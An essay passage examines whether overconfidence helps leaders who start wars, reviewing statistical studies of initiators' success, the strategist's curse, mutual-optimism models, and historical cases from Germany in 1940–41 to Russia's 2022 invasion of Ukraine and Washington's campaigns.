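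Democracies had started only about 15 of these wars, so a few changes to the list make a large difference. Reiter and Stam left out draws and didn't separate the original target of an attack from states that joined the war later. When the political scientist Alexander Downes (2009) included draws and put the late joiners in their own category, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Draws alone can change the result noticeably. For example, if initiators won 50 of 100 wars, lost 35 and drew 15, their win rate would be 59% without the draws and 50% with them.

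Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* (2010) covers wars since 1648 that involved great powers or rising ones. Lebow has since written that leaders lose more than half of the wars they start, and that the failure rate since 1945 is over 80%, compared with the 67% implied by Lindley and Schildkraut's figures. Part of the gap is probably because he considers whether a war achieved its political goals, and a military victory can still leave a government worse off years later.

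In *How Initiators End Their Wars*, Slantchev (2004) analysed 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, whereas Lindley and Schildkraut counted 79 over almost the same years. His results supported the prediction that initiators do worse the longer a war lasts. They also supported the predictions that what the sides learn during a war outweighs what they knew beforehand, and that stronger initiators are slower to revise their expectations. An initiator that picked its target well will usually win quickly, so long wars will include many in which the initiator misjudged its target. This could explain why initiators do badly in long wars even if fighting on is sometimes the right choice.

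### Choosing whom to fight

Even if everyone agreed on how often initiators win, that rate wouldn't show whether attacking first had helped. Suppose that in wars between a strong state and a weak one, the strong side wins 75% of the time, whoever attacks first. If strong states start 80% of these wars, initiators will win 65% of them, although attacking first gave nobody an advantage. Initiators also choose when to fight. A state may wait to attack until its neighbour is busy with another war, and then win more because it was patient than because it was bold.

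The target's choices, by contrast, lower the attacker's win rate. Suppose a leader makes demands on 100 neighbours. Sixty are weak and give way. The other 40 are as strong as he is, so they fight, and he wins half of those wars. His win rate is only 50%, but he gets what he wants 80 times. A list of wars would leave out the 60 concessions, which are the same kind of unopposed gain that bold individuals made in Johnson and Fowler's model.

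States that have won before also attack more. In *War Initiation and Selection by Consequences*, Nevin (1996) tested whether the results of past wars affect a nation's tendency to start new ones, using two lists of wars, from 1495 to 1815 and from 1816 to 1990. In both, the proportion of wars that a nation initiated rose with each successive win and fell with each successive loss. Nations also started a new war sooner after a win than after a loss. But a strong nation would win more and attack more even if past wins had no effect on its decisions.

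If Nevin's pattern does reflect learning, it counts against the simulation, in which defeated states kept their old opinion of themselves. Johnson and colleagues cite historical studies suggesting that states often don't change their behaviour after failures. Both findings can be true, since a state may become less eager to attack after a defeat but still not learn enough from it.

### The strategist's curse

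The political scientist Dan Altman argued in *The Strategist's Curse* (2015) that leaders who start wars may be too optimistic even if leaders in general are not. A leader usually compares several plans and acts on the one that looks best. Some of his estimates are too high and some too low, and a plan is more likely to look best if he has overestimated it. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win it and then regret the price.

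Suppose a leader's staff draws up ten plans of attack, each with a true 50% chance of success. The staff's estimates are off by 20 points, as often too high as too low, so they rate about five plans at 30% and five at 70%. The leader carries out only the plans rated 70%, so he expects to win 70% of his attacks but wins 50% on average. The staff's estimates are right on average, but the leader is overconfident about every plan he carries out.

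If a victory is worth 100 and each attack costs 55, a leader whose staff puts the chance of victory at 70% when it is 50% expects to gain 15 per attack on average but loses 5. Attacking only when the odds look good doesn't protect him, because the plans that look good are the ones his staff has overrated.

Having more plans makes the problem worse. A leader with one plan would have an even chance of seeing odds of 30% and staying at home. With ten plans, the chance that at least one looks like 70% is 99.9%. The same happens if the errors follow a bell curve instead of having a fixed size. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equal plans will look like 65% on average, and the best of 100 will look like 75%. A large and inventive general staff could therefore talk its government into a war that it would have avoided with a smaller staff.

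A leader can correct for the curse by asking how often plans that looked this good have worked in the past, and lowering his estimate accordingly. He should lower it further if the enemy has seen his preparations and still refuses to give way, because the enemy may know something about its own strength that he doesn't. So the curse affects only leaders who fail to adjust for selection, but it can affect them even if they don't overrate themselves.

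The curse also weakens the historical case that overconfidence causes war. Suppose 100 leaders each consider one plan with a true 50% chance of success, and again half overestimate that chance by 20 points and half underestimate it by 20. The 50 who estimate 70% attack, and the 50 who estimate 30% do nothing. Historians who study the 50 wars will find that every initiator was too optimistic and may conclude that leaders suffer from positive illusions. The 50 pessimists were just as wrong, but few historians will write about wars that never started. Johnson's thesis partly avoids this problem because it also covers two crises that ended peacefully.

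### Southern presidents and their disputes

Testing whether boldness helps requires leaders who differ in boldness but face similar situations. In *Honor and War*, Dafoe and Caughey (2016) looked for such leaders among American presidents, about a third of whom grew up in the South. Psychologists and historians describe the white South as having a culture of honour, in which a man must show that he will fight to defend himself and keep his word. In experiments by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, Southerners became more upset and behaved more aggressively than other Americans after an insult.

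Dafoe's doctoral dissertation, *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (2012), describes an earlier version of the study in detail. It treats honour as an extra loss from backing down once a leader's reputation is at stake. A president who cares about honour may judge the odds correctly and needn't like risk. In the example of Powell's formula for resolve, the state would accept a risk of disaster of up to 10%. If honour raised its loss from 10 to 30 when it backed down, it would accept up to 20%.

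Dafoe and Caughey predicted from their models that, once a dispute had become militarised, a president who cared more about his reputation would be more likely to use force, the dispute would last longer, and he would be more likely to win it. They classified a president as Southern if he was born and raised in the South, or if he was either born or raised there and also spent his early political career there. Eleven presidents qualified, from James Madison to George W. Bush.

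The results fit all three predictions. Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve American force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. The published sample includes 215 disputes between the United States and one other country from 1816 to 2010, according to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*. The 2012 version had 192 such disputes, 64 of them under Southern presidents.

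These 192 disputes are not independent evidence, because one president's disputes tend to resemble each other. Dafoe and Caughey therefore kept each president's disputes together and randomly shuffled the labels "Southern" and "non-Southern" among the presidents. In the 2012 version, a random shuffle produced a difference at least as large as the real one 3.2% of the time for the use of force, 8.3% for duration and 4.5% for victory. A test that combined all three gave 3.0%.

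Southern presidents might just have governed in more violent times, so Dafoe and Caughey also matched each of them with a president from elsewhere who took office in similar circumstances. These included the year, US power, the time since the last war and the number of recent disputes. Further rounds of matching added the president's party, length of term and military service, as well as the state of the economy and control of Congress. The differences remained, though the evidence for them was usually weaker.

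Dafoe and Caughey defend the comparison by arguing that voters rarely choose a president for his foreign policy, so a Southerner's election has little to do with the disputes that follow. Three of the Southerners took office only because a president from elsewhere had died. These cases come closest to an experiment, but they are too few to analyse separately.

### Objections to the comparison

The statistical evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. In the 2012 version, Dafoe and Caughey repeated the combined test in 96 ways, varying the matching, the sample, the statistical measure and the classification of two presidents with mixed backgrounds, Harry Truman and George W. Bush. The median p-value was 6.7%, just above the usual threshold of 5%. For two-party disputes, which fit their theory best, the p-values ranged from 1.5% to 15.3%. The tests counted only differences in the predicted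 direction, which is defensible when a theory makes a firm prediction, but counting differences in either direction would have roughly doubled the p-values.

Matching also leaves only seven non-Southern presidents for comparison in the version with the most controls. Martin Van Buren is the match for Madison, Monroe and Polk, and John F. Kennedy for both Lyndon Johnson and Jimmy Carter. Bill Clinton's match is Franklin Roosevelt, who took office 60 years before him. Anything unusual about Van Buren's or Kennedy's term therefore has a large effect on the result.

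Southern presidents may also differ from others in ways unrelated to honour. Dafoe and Caughey considered racism, the South's farming economy, its distrust of central government and its loyalty to the Democratic Party, and judged that none of these could explain the whole pattern. For example, if racism had led Southerners to underrate non-white opponents, they should have had more disputes with such countries, but their share of these disputes was slightly smaller.

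A harder explanation to exclude is that Southern presidents simply liked fighting more or saw less harm in it, which could produce much the same behaviour. Dafoe and Caughey reply that Southern and other presidents got into disputes at the same rate, about 1.6 a year, whereas men who enjoyed fighting should have got into more. This is reasonable, but the same rate could include different kinds of dispute. Southern presidents might have started more disputes while other countries challenged them less, for instance. The 2012 version also mentions a 2008 working paper that looked only at disputes in which the United States was the target, on the grounds that these were the ones in which it had been insulted. That paper found no difference between Southern and other presidents in how far they escalated.

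The database of disputes contains many errors too. Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years checking it for *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*. They recommended dropping 251 cases, more than a tenth of the total, because they found no militarised incident in the historical record or the dispute was already listed under another entry. Errors like these probably affect Southern and other presidents alike, so they are more likely to blur a difference than to create one. But victories are rare in the sample, so recoding a few could noticeably change the three-to-one ratio.

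### Does refusing to back down pay?

If the pattern is real, it is better evidence for resolve than the laboratory studies, because these were actual disputes and the bolder leaders won more of them. But the study counts a victory whenever the other side lost or gave way, whatever the winner's losses. Dafoe concludes that the greater chance of victory came with longer and more violent disputes. The study doesn't compare deaths, because the sample was too small to test for a difference. A president who won twice as many prizes could still have ended up worse off after costs, like the bold state that fought for all ten prizes when each fight cost 45.

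The United States also ran little risk of defeat in most of these disputes. It lost four of the 192 two-party disputes in the 2012 version, one of them under a Southerner. Since Southerners won nearly three times as often as other presidents, the others can hardly have won more than 40% of their disputes, so most of theirs must have ended without a winner. Southern presidents seem to have turned draws into victories. A weaker state that refused to back down might turn draws into defeats.

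Dafoe and Caughey's method of counting long disputes may also make stubborn presidents look more successful than they were. They recorded a draw if a dispute outlasted the term of the president who began it, so a president who refused to back down and left a losing struggle to his successor would not be assigned the defeat. Lyndon Johnson, whom they compare with Kennedy to illustrate the theory, refused to withdraw from Vietnam and left the war to Richard Nixon. The rule can also hide a late victory.

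It is also unclear how the resolve worked. An opponent may have yielded because he believed the president wouldn't, or American forces may simply have beaten him. In a passage that appears in Washington Monthly's *Are Threats More Credible When They Come From Democracies* (2012), Downes and Todd Sechser object that studies claiming democracies do better in crises rely on data that mix victories by brute force with victories by threat. They examined more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 and found no sign that democracies' threats worked better. Southern presidents used force twice as often, so force may explain many of their victories. If so, their record provides little evidence about whether a reputation for resolve makes rivals yield.

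Dafoe's dissertation tests the theory a second way, by comparing each leader's early years in office with his later ones, for leaders around the world. This removes lasting differences in character and upbringing, which the comparison of presidents can't do. New leaders should care more about their reputations, because they have less of one and more time to benefit from it. Dafoe finds large differences in the predicted direction. New leaders are also less experienced and may face more challenges from rivals who want to test them, but Dafoe examined several such alternative explanations and rejected them.

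States often seem to go to war for standing. Dafoe notes that Lebow attributed 73 of his 94 wars mainly to standing or revenge, but Lebow also finds that most states that start wars fail. If both findings are right, concern for honour often leads states into wars they would have done better to avoid, even if it helps the United States win disputes it is already in.

### Leaders' backgrounds and personalities

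In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis looked for traits that make leaders more warlike by connecting leaders' life histories with the conflicts their countries entered. Horowitz and Stam had earlier found that leaders were most likely to start disputes and wars if they had served in the military without seeing combat, or if they had once been rebels. Perhaps military training makes force seem a normal tool of policy, while combat also teaches leaders the harm it does. Successful rebels have already survived a great risk, so they may be confident, tolerant of risk, or both.

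The political scientist John Harden used experts' personality ratings to measure narcissism in American presidents, and found that wars lasted longer under the more narcissistic ones. Disputes under Southern presidents also lasted longer, but the two groups may prolong conflicts for different reasons. A narcissist may continue a war because he wants an outcome that makes him look good, even when the country would gain by stopping.

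These studies help predict who will start or prolong a war, but not who will gain from it. A leader's background may also reflect the country's situation, since a former rebel may reach power in a country with many enemies, and a country at risk of war may prefer a leader who has served in the military. Background alone can't separate beliefs from preferences. A man who served without seeing combat may underestimate the harm war does or care less about it.

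### How well officials judge the odds

Leaders rely on advisers to estimate their chances of winning, and researchers can test advisers' judgement directly. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident.

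The test measures calibration, or how closely a person's stated odds match how often he is right. If an official gives each of 100 statements a 90% chance of being true, about 90 should be. If only 70 are true, he is too sure of himself. This kind of overconfidence is closest to what Moore and Healy call overprecision. The test shows that officials overrate their knowledge, but not that they overrate their own side's strength.

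Friedman also found that the officials were especially prone to false positives, or thinking something is true when it is not. The effect on a decision about war may depend on how the question is worded. An official who tends to say yes will overrate the chance of success if asked whether an offensive will work, and the chance of failure if asked whether it will fail. Staff who have written a plan will probably ask whether it will work.

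This tendency would make the strategist's curse worse. Suppose the staff in the earlier example also overrates every plan by 10 points. Plans with a true 50% chance will then be rated either 40% or 80%, and the leader will be 30 points too optimistic about the ones he chooses. The curse does the most damage to leaders who take estimates at face value, and the officials Friedman studied evidently didn't allow enough for their own errors.

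Friedman notes that the officials had strong incentives to be accurate but shared the general public's biases. Professional experience evidently doesn't remove overconfidence, just as years of ratings didn't remove it in chess players. But two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. If people inherited a level of confidence that suited past conflicts, as Johnson and Fowler suggested, a government can apparently reduce at least some of the resulting error with brief training. Friedman's test doesn't show whether officials who judge statements better would also give better advice about war, where ambition and loyalty affect what they are willing to say.

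## Did overconfidence cause the defeats it is blamed for?

The officials Friedman tested were too sure of what they knew, and governments go to war on the advice of such people. That doesn't show that overconfidence caused any particular war or defeat. A leader who loses may have judged the odds correctly and had bad luck, or may have expected to lose and attacked anyway. To distinguish these cases from overconfidence, we need an account of how optimism leads to war and a record of what leaders expected before they knew the result.

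### Can both sides reasonably expect to win?

Blainey's idea that wars begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength is known in political science as the mutual optimism explanation. Stephen Van Evera wrote in *Causes of War* (1999) that at least some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same optimism may have preceded many crises that ended peacefully. But the logic seems simple, since with enough false optimism no division of the prize satisfies both sides.

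It is harder to see why sensible leaders would stay so hopeful, since an enemy willing to fight presumably has reasons of his own. Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) builds a proof on this idea and illustrates it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then announce simultaneously whether they want to play. If both do, the player with the higher number wins 1, the player with the lower number loses 1, and each pays a small cost. If either declines, nothing happens.

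If Alice considered only her own die, she would play with a four, a five or a six. But Bob would reason the same way, so if he agrees to play, he has at least a four. Alice then can't win with a four, and with a five she is as likely to lose as to win, so she should play only with a six. The same is true for Bob. Since two sixes tie, both would pay the cost of playing and win nothing, so neither ever plays, whatever they roll.

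In a crisis, governments have secret reports about their troops and allies. A government with a favorable report should infer that an enemy who stands firm probably has one too. Fey and Ramsay prove that when governments reason this way, optimism can't cause a war if war requires both sides to stand firm and either side can always choose a settlement instead. They made these assumptions to separate optimism from the other causes of war, and don't claim that every crisis fits them. The result holds even if leaders make some errors of reasoning, such as taking information at face value.

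Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that a state can't normally impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. They think the proof rules out war because it assumes a state can do this, and that optimism has nothing to do with the result. In the standard model they defend, one state makes a final offer to a dissatisfied neighbour without knowing the neighbour's strength.

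Suppose a territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. The neighbour would win 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so war is worth 60 to a strong neighbour and 20 to a weak one. An offer of 60 always keeps the peace, while an offer of 20 satisfies only a weak neighbour. The table shows the average payoff to the state making the offer.

| | Neighbour is weak | Neighbour is strong |
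|---|---|---|
| Offers 20 | 80 | 20 (war) |
| Offers 60 | 40 | 40 |

The low offer is better if the chance of a strong neighbour is below two thirds. A state that puts this chance at 50% should offer 20, even though this will lead to war half the time. War breaks out only if one state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the other is strong enough to refuse it. Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism. After a refusal, the first state knows that its neighbour is strong, and it would rather hand over 60 than fight. But if it raised its offer after every refusal, weak neighbours would refuse too.

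Nobody in this example is overconfident. The neighbour knows its own strength, and the state that offers 20 is making a sensible bet on correct odds. Overconfidence leads states to make bad bets as well. If the chance that the neighbour was strong were really 80% and the state still believed it was 50%, it would offer 20, fight four times in five, and average 32 instead of the 40 it would have kept by making a generous offer.

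Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that in models where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Optimism on one side can be enough. If the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the odds are actually even, a state that puts its own chance of winning at 75% will demand at least 65, while an opponent that judges the odds correctly will give up at most 60.

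Another answer to the dice puzzle is that states fight for more than one reason. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, points out that a highly resolved state may attack even if it thinks it will probably lose, so its enemy can't infer from its eagerness that it has had good news about the military balance. In the dice game, suppose everyone knows that half of all players will play whatever they roll. Alice then learns much less from Bob's willingness to play, and it makes sense for the calculating players to play with a five or a six. A calculating player with a five can then meet one with a six, and both have good reason to expect a gain.

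Debs applies this to the outbreak of the First World War. When Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. He argues that Russian officials had little confidence in victory but preferred war because of their resolve, while French and German leaders welcomed the mobilisation because it justified their own plans to attack. He adds that leaders have good reasons to predict a quick victory in public whatever they believe, because doing so protects their honour and encourages their troops. Confident speeches on the eve of war are therefore not enough to show that leaders expected to win.

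### After the decision

In these models, leaders weigh the odds until the last moment. Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue in *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011) that real leaders often stop earlier. The title refers to the river Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, committing himself to civil war. The theory borrows a distinction from the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer. People who are still choosing a goal weigh the arguments for and against it fairly evenly. Once they have chosen, they focus on carrying it out and pay more attention to reasons it will work. In an experiment Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney published in 1989, people who had been planning how to carry out a decision overestimated their control over a light that came on regardless of what they did, while people who were still deliberating were more realistic.

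Johnson and Tierney think that once leaders believe war is imminent, they become more confident of winning it, even if the military balance hasn't changed. They plan more aggressively and take less notice of warnings. If they are wrong that war is coming, their new confidence may bring it about. Johnson and Tierney use this theory to explain why European leaders who had long worried about a great war became more hopeful as it approached in 1914.

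The Rubicon theory is hard to test because leaders who are already optimistic are more likely to choose war. The strategist's curse also produces overconfident attackers, since leaders pick the plans their staffs have overrated. But that overconfidence is already present when a leader chooses, while the Rubicon theory predicts that his confidence will keep rising afterwards without new information. Checking this would take a series of dated, private estimates by the same person, and few leaders leave such a record.

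### Germany in 1940 and 1941

In the autumn of 1939, Hitler wanted to attack France at once. The army's commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, and its chief of staff, Franz Halder, thought the army wasn't ready, and Brauchitsch told Hitler so in November. Bad weather and other delays put the attack off until spring, and by then the plan had become bolder. Most of the tanks would drive through the wooded hills of the Ardennes to the Channel, to cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Fedor von Bock, who commanded one of the three German army groups, objected that the advance would expose its flank to the French and crowd the tanks onto a few mountain roads under the threat of air attack.

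Halder had doubted the Ardennes plan before he adopted it. According to Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2005), he said he would keep to it even if it had only a 10% chance of success, because nothing else could destroy the enemy. He was accepting a known risk, not overestimating his chances. The Allies had more tanks than Germany, and Halder seems to have thought a cautious attack would lead to a long war that Germany would lose. A side that is behind has good reason to choose the riskier method. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice six weeks later.

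The attack on the Soviet Union the next year was a different kind of mistake. Hitler's directive of December 1940 called for a quick campaign, to be finished before the war with Britain ended. An early army study had estimated that the campaign would take 9 to 17 weeks, and the army planned winter clothing only for the smaller force it expected to leave in Russia. The navy's commander, Erich Raeder, wanted to defeat Britain first. Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office, warned of fuel and rubber shortages.

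On 3 July 1941, eleven days after the invasion began, Halder wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to say the campaign had been won in two weeks. On 11 August he wrote that the Germans had underestimated the Russian colossus. They had reckoned on about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. In December the Soviets drove the Germans back from Moscow.

Success in France may have increased this confidence. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister, recalled Hitler saying after France's defeat that a campaign against Russia would be child's play by comparison. Speer published this long after the war, so it is weaker evidence than Halder's diary. A victory should make a general somewhat more confident. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that his army is excellent, with an 80% chance of winning such a campaign, or ordinary, with a 40% chance.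 His overall chance is 60%. If he wins, he should think his army is twice as likely to be excellent as ordinary, and raise his estimate for the next campaign to 67%. But this assumes the next enemy is equally hard to beat, and the Soviet Union had far more men and space than France.

Germany's enemies made the same mistake. The day after the invasion, the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told President Roosevelt that his military advisers expected Germany to need at least one month and possibly three to beat the Soviet Union. They had no reason to flatter the German army, but they had seen Stalin purge his generals and the Red Army struggle against much smaller Finland in the winter of 1939–40. The states in Johnson and colleagues' simulation misjudged only their own strength, whereas the German planners seem mainly to have misjudged the enemy's, an error that bad information alone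 can cause.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders attacked the United States although many of them doubted they could win. Japan bought most of its oil from America, which cut off the supply in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The American government wanted Japan to leave China. Japan had enough oil stored for about two years, or less if it fought.

That August, a group of young officials and officers at a government research institute simulated a war with the United States and told the cabinet that Japan would lose. Tojo Hideki, then army minister, dismissed this as a paper exercise and recalled that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either. Navy leaders were also pessimistic. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who devised the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence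 in what would follow. In September 1941 the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, compared Japan to a patient who might die in surgery but would certainly waste away without it. When the army's chief of staff gave an optimistic estimate, the emperor reminded him that he had once promised to settle the war in China in a month, and that it was still going on four years later.

Tojo, by then prime minister, told a conference with the emperor in November that Japan would become a third-class nation within a few years if it did nothing. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1988 that Japan's leaders were choosing between two repugnant options and that calling them irrational explains little.

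An attack can still be a bad gamble when the leaders who order it doubt they will win. A government that puts its chance of victory at 10% can prefer war only if it thinks submission is worth almost nothing, or if it likes risk. Japan's leaders seem to have thought submission was worth almost nothing, which in Powell's terms means they had high resolve.

Japan's leaders also wrongly counted on Germany to defeat or at least tie down Britain and the Soviet Union, and on the United States to accept a negotiated peace once it had suffered enough losses. Pearl Harbor made Americans much less willing to negotiate. Japan's leaders misjudged American resolve, but they judged the industrial balance correctly (America made more than ten times as much steel). Knowing more about American politics might therefore have stopped them, but knowing more about its factories would not have.

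### Iraq in 2003

American leaders correctly expected to win the invasion of Iraq quickly, but they underestimated the difficulty of the occupation. In February 2003 the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said the war could last six days or six weeks, but he doubted it would last six months. American troops took Baghdad in three weeks. Vice-President Dick Cheney had predicted that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators. In August 2002 military planners had projected that only 5,000 American troops would be in Iraq by December 2006. The actual number was more than 130,000, and they were fighting an insurgency in the middle of a civil war. About 4,500 Americans and far more Iraqis had died by the time the troops left in 2011.

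In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the judgements of American spy agencies, warned leaders that Iraq was deeply divided and that its groups might well fight each other unless an occupying force prevented it. In February the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told senators that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, called such estimates wildly off the mark.

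The record fits the Rubicon theory fairly well, since officials rejected warnings about the occupation while preparing for the invasion. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that the administration wanted the war and avoided publicly endorsing estimates like Shinseki's because they would have made it harder to persuade Congress and the voters. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson and colleagues quote President George W. Bush in 2006: "You can't fake it. You have to believe it." He presumably meant that a leader can't inspire others without conviction. If leaders think confidence is part of their job, their public forecasts reflect that belief at least as much as their estimate of the odds.

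Saddam Hussein was overconfident too. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a study for the American military based on interviews with captured Iraqi officials and on their documents, found that he had expected France and Russia to restrain the United States and had thought the Americans would not accept the casualties needed to reach Baghdad. Both sides therefore fit Blainey's pattern, though only one was wrong about the fighting. A list of wars that treated the fall of Baghdad as the end of this one would show a quick win for the initiator.

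*Leveraging evolved instincts*, Blumstein's (2021) favourable review of Johnson's *Strategic Instincts*, uses Iraq as its example of how overconfidence can blind leaders to a rational assessment. The US government's misjudgment was selective, since it misjudged the occupation but had a good estimate of its army's chances against Iraq's.

### Ukraine in 2022

Russia planned to overrun Ukraine in ten days, occupy it and annex it by August 2022, according to *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a report by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute. Russian forces north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one. But Russia kept the plan so secret that many units learned of it only hours before they crossed the border, and nobody had prepared a fallback in case the Ukrainians kept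 fighting. Russia abandoned its advance on Kyiv within six weeks, and its troops were still fighting in Ukraine three years later.

Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general, and the account draws on Ukrainian military data. Its evidence for what Russian leaders believed is the orders they gave, which is weaker than a diary like Halder's. Still, the orders are hard to explain unless the planners expected little resistance, because a force of under 200,000 could hardly have occupied a hostile country of about 40 million people.

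Some Russians had predicted the outcome. Three weeks before the invasion, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok wrote in a Russian military weekly that nobody in Ukraine would greet the army with bread, salt and flowers, and that air strikes would not win the war in a few hours. President Vladimir Putin seems to have asked his senior advisers for support more than advice. At a televised meeting three days before the invasion, he called on them one by one to back recognition of two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine. When the head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly. By then most of the invasion force was in place.

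As in 1941, the defender's friends made a similar mistake. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. American intelligence predicted the invasion correctly but overestimated the Russian army and underestimated the Ukrainians' will to resist. Putin's positive illusions can't explain the American error. Both governments may have judged Russia's army by its numbers and equipment, and Ukraine's by its poor performance in 2014. But Putin risked an army on his estimate, and the absence of a fallback plan shows that he or his planners were far too sure of it. In Moore and Healy's terms, they showed overprecision as well as overplacement.

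### Washington and the British

In each of these cases, the attacker either suffered for an overly hopeful forecast or had doubts. Johnson thinks overconfidence helped in some other cases, and his main example in *Strategic Instincts* (2020) is George Washington, who led the American rebels against Britain from 1775 to 1783.

The American rebels lost most of the battles and struggled to keep an army in the field. Johnson argues that Washington carried on, and eventually won, largely because he was so confident. His best example is Washington's surprise attack across the icy Delaware River at Christmas 1776. According to Ethical Systems, Johnson quotes the historian Joseph Ellis, who thought more aggressive British tactics could probably have ended the revolution in November 1776. Blumstein says Johnson portrays Washington as "overconfident to the point of arrogance".

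Washington's letters suggest a less confident man. When he accepted the command in June 1775, he told Congress that he did not think himself equal to it. Gentlemen were expected to show such modesty, but Washington had less reason to pretend in private. On 18 December 1776, a week before he crossed the Delaware, he wrote to his brother Samuel that unless a new army could be recruited quickly, "the game is pretty near up". Most of his soldiers' enlistments expired at the end of the month. He would lose the army anyway if he stayed put, so a risky attack made sense for someone who judged his position accurately. Washington tolerated risk, as Halder did in 1940.

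Chartable's *How George Washington Defeated the British Empire*, a summary of a lecture by the military historian Thomas Ricks, offers almost the opposite explanation. Washington was inclined to attack, but he came to see that battles would not win this war and moved away from an offensive strategy. The British failed to adjust, and "that made all the difference". Washington's correspondence also supports Ricks. In 1776 his generals talked him out of storming Boston, and that September he advised Congress to avoid a general battle and draw the war out. On this account, he succeeded by restraining his boldness, with help from advisers who disagreed with him. France also sent money, troops and a fleet, without which he could hardly have trapped the British at Yorktown in 1781.

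Johnson accepts that the British were overconfident too, and that others have blamed their defeat on it. In Blumstein's account, the difference is that British leaders dismissed the rebels and failed to press their advantage when they could have destroyed them, while their commanders in the field lacked confidence. This makes the theory hard to refute, because if overconfidence can make one side persevere and the other relax, it can explain victory and defeat equally well.

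In Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's contest models, overconfidence makes a favourite try less hard but can make an underdog try harder. Britain was the favourite and Washington the underdog, so overconfidence could have reduced Britain's effort and increased Washington's. This would improve Johnson's argument, but it also predicts that overconfidence would harm most great powers, because they are usually the favourites.

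Blumstein notes other examples from the book, including General George Patton's advice that a soldier must have no doubts about his ability, and an estimate that Napoleon's presence on the battlefield raised French morale as much as 40,000 extra troops would have. These examples concern how hard soldiers fight after their commander has chosen the battle, and their confidence can help win it even if he had accurate doubts about winning when he chose it. Washington and Napoleon were close enough to the fighting for their soldiers and enemies to see how sure they looked. Johnson and colleagues themselves suggested in *Dead Certain* that overconfidence may have lost some of its old advantages because modern leaders are too far away for that.

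The psychologist Max Beilby, who reviewed the book for Ethical Systems, found several of its arguments compelling but objected that much of the research behind it comes from North America and Western Europe. Overconfidence varies between cultures, so a bias found among American students may not be an instinct that influences every government.

### Hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each possible result had been. Those he told that a particular result had happened rated it as more likely than others did, even though he asked them to judge only from the account. People who read about a defeat are likely to find the warnings obvious and the leader who ignored them foolish, though they might have called him bold if he had won.

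The British decision to fight on in 1940 shows how much judgments of overconfidence depend on the result. In late May, with France collapsing, Britain's military chiefs advised that the country could not continue with any chance of success unless the United States gave full economic and financial support. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to explore peace terms, but Churchill refused. He expected America to enter the war much sooner than it did, and he and his advisers thought the German economy was already under severe strain. Both beliefs were false. The historian David Reynolds subtitled a 1985 essay on the decision "right policy, wrong reasons". This is probably a better example than Washington's of false optimism helping a leader hold out. If Germany had won, historians would probably count Churchill's hopes among the worst delusions of the war.

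Johnson is right that counting only the failures of bias, and not its successes, gives a distorted picture. He blames Britain's appeasement of Hitler, for example, partly on Neville Chamberlain's reluctance to believe that Hitler's aggression was deliberate. But choosing successful leaders and then looking for overconfidence in them is no better than doing the same with failed leaders.

The result of a single war is weak evidence of whether a leader's forecast was sensible. Suppose a leader puts his chance of victory at 70%, and an observer thinks before the war that the true chance is equally likely to be 70% or 50%. The observer should raise the probability that the leader was overconfident from 50% to only 63% if he loses, and lower it to 42% if he wins. If 100 leaders each fight a war with a 70% chance of victory and forecast that chance accurately, about 30 of them will still lose and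 look overconfident.

Detailed forecasts are easier to judge than a bare prediction of victory. Bad luck cannot easily explain an error as large as expecting to need 5,000 troops after four years when the true number is 130,000, or allowing ten days for a war that lasts years. The most useful forecasts are also private and dated, because Debs's point about public optimism applies to all wartime speeches, and because people rewrite their memories. Halder's diary entries of July and August 1941 are therefore better evidence than Hitler's remark about child's play, which Speer published decades later.

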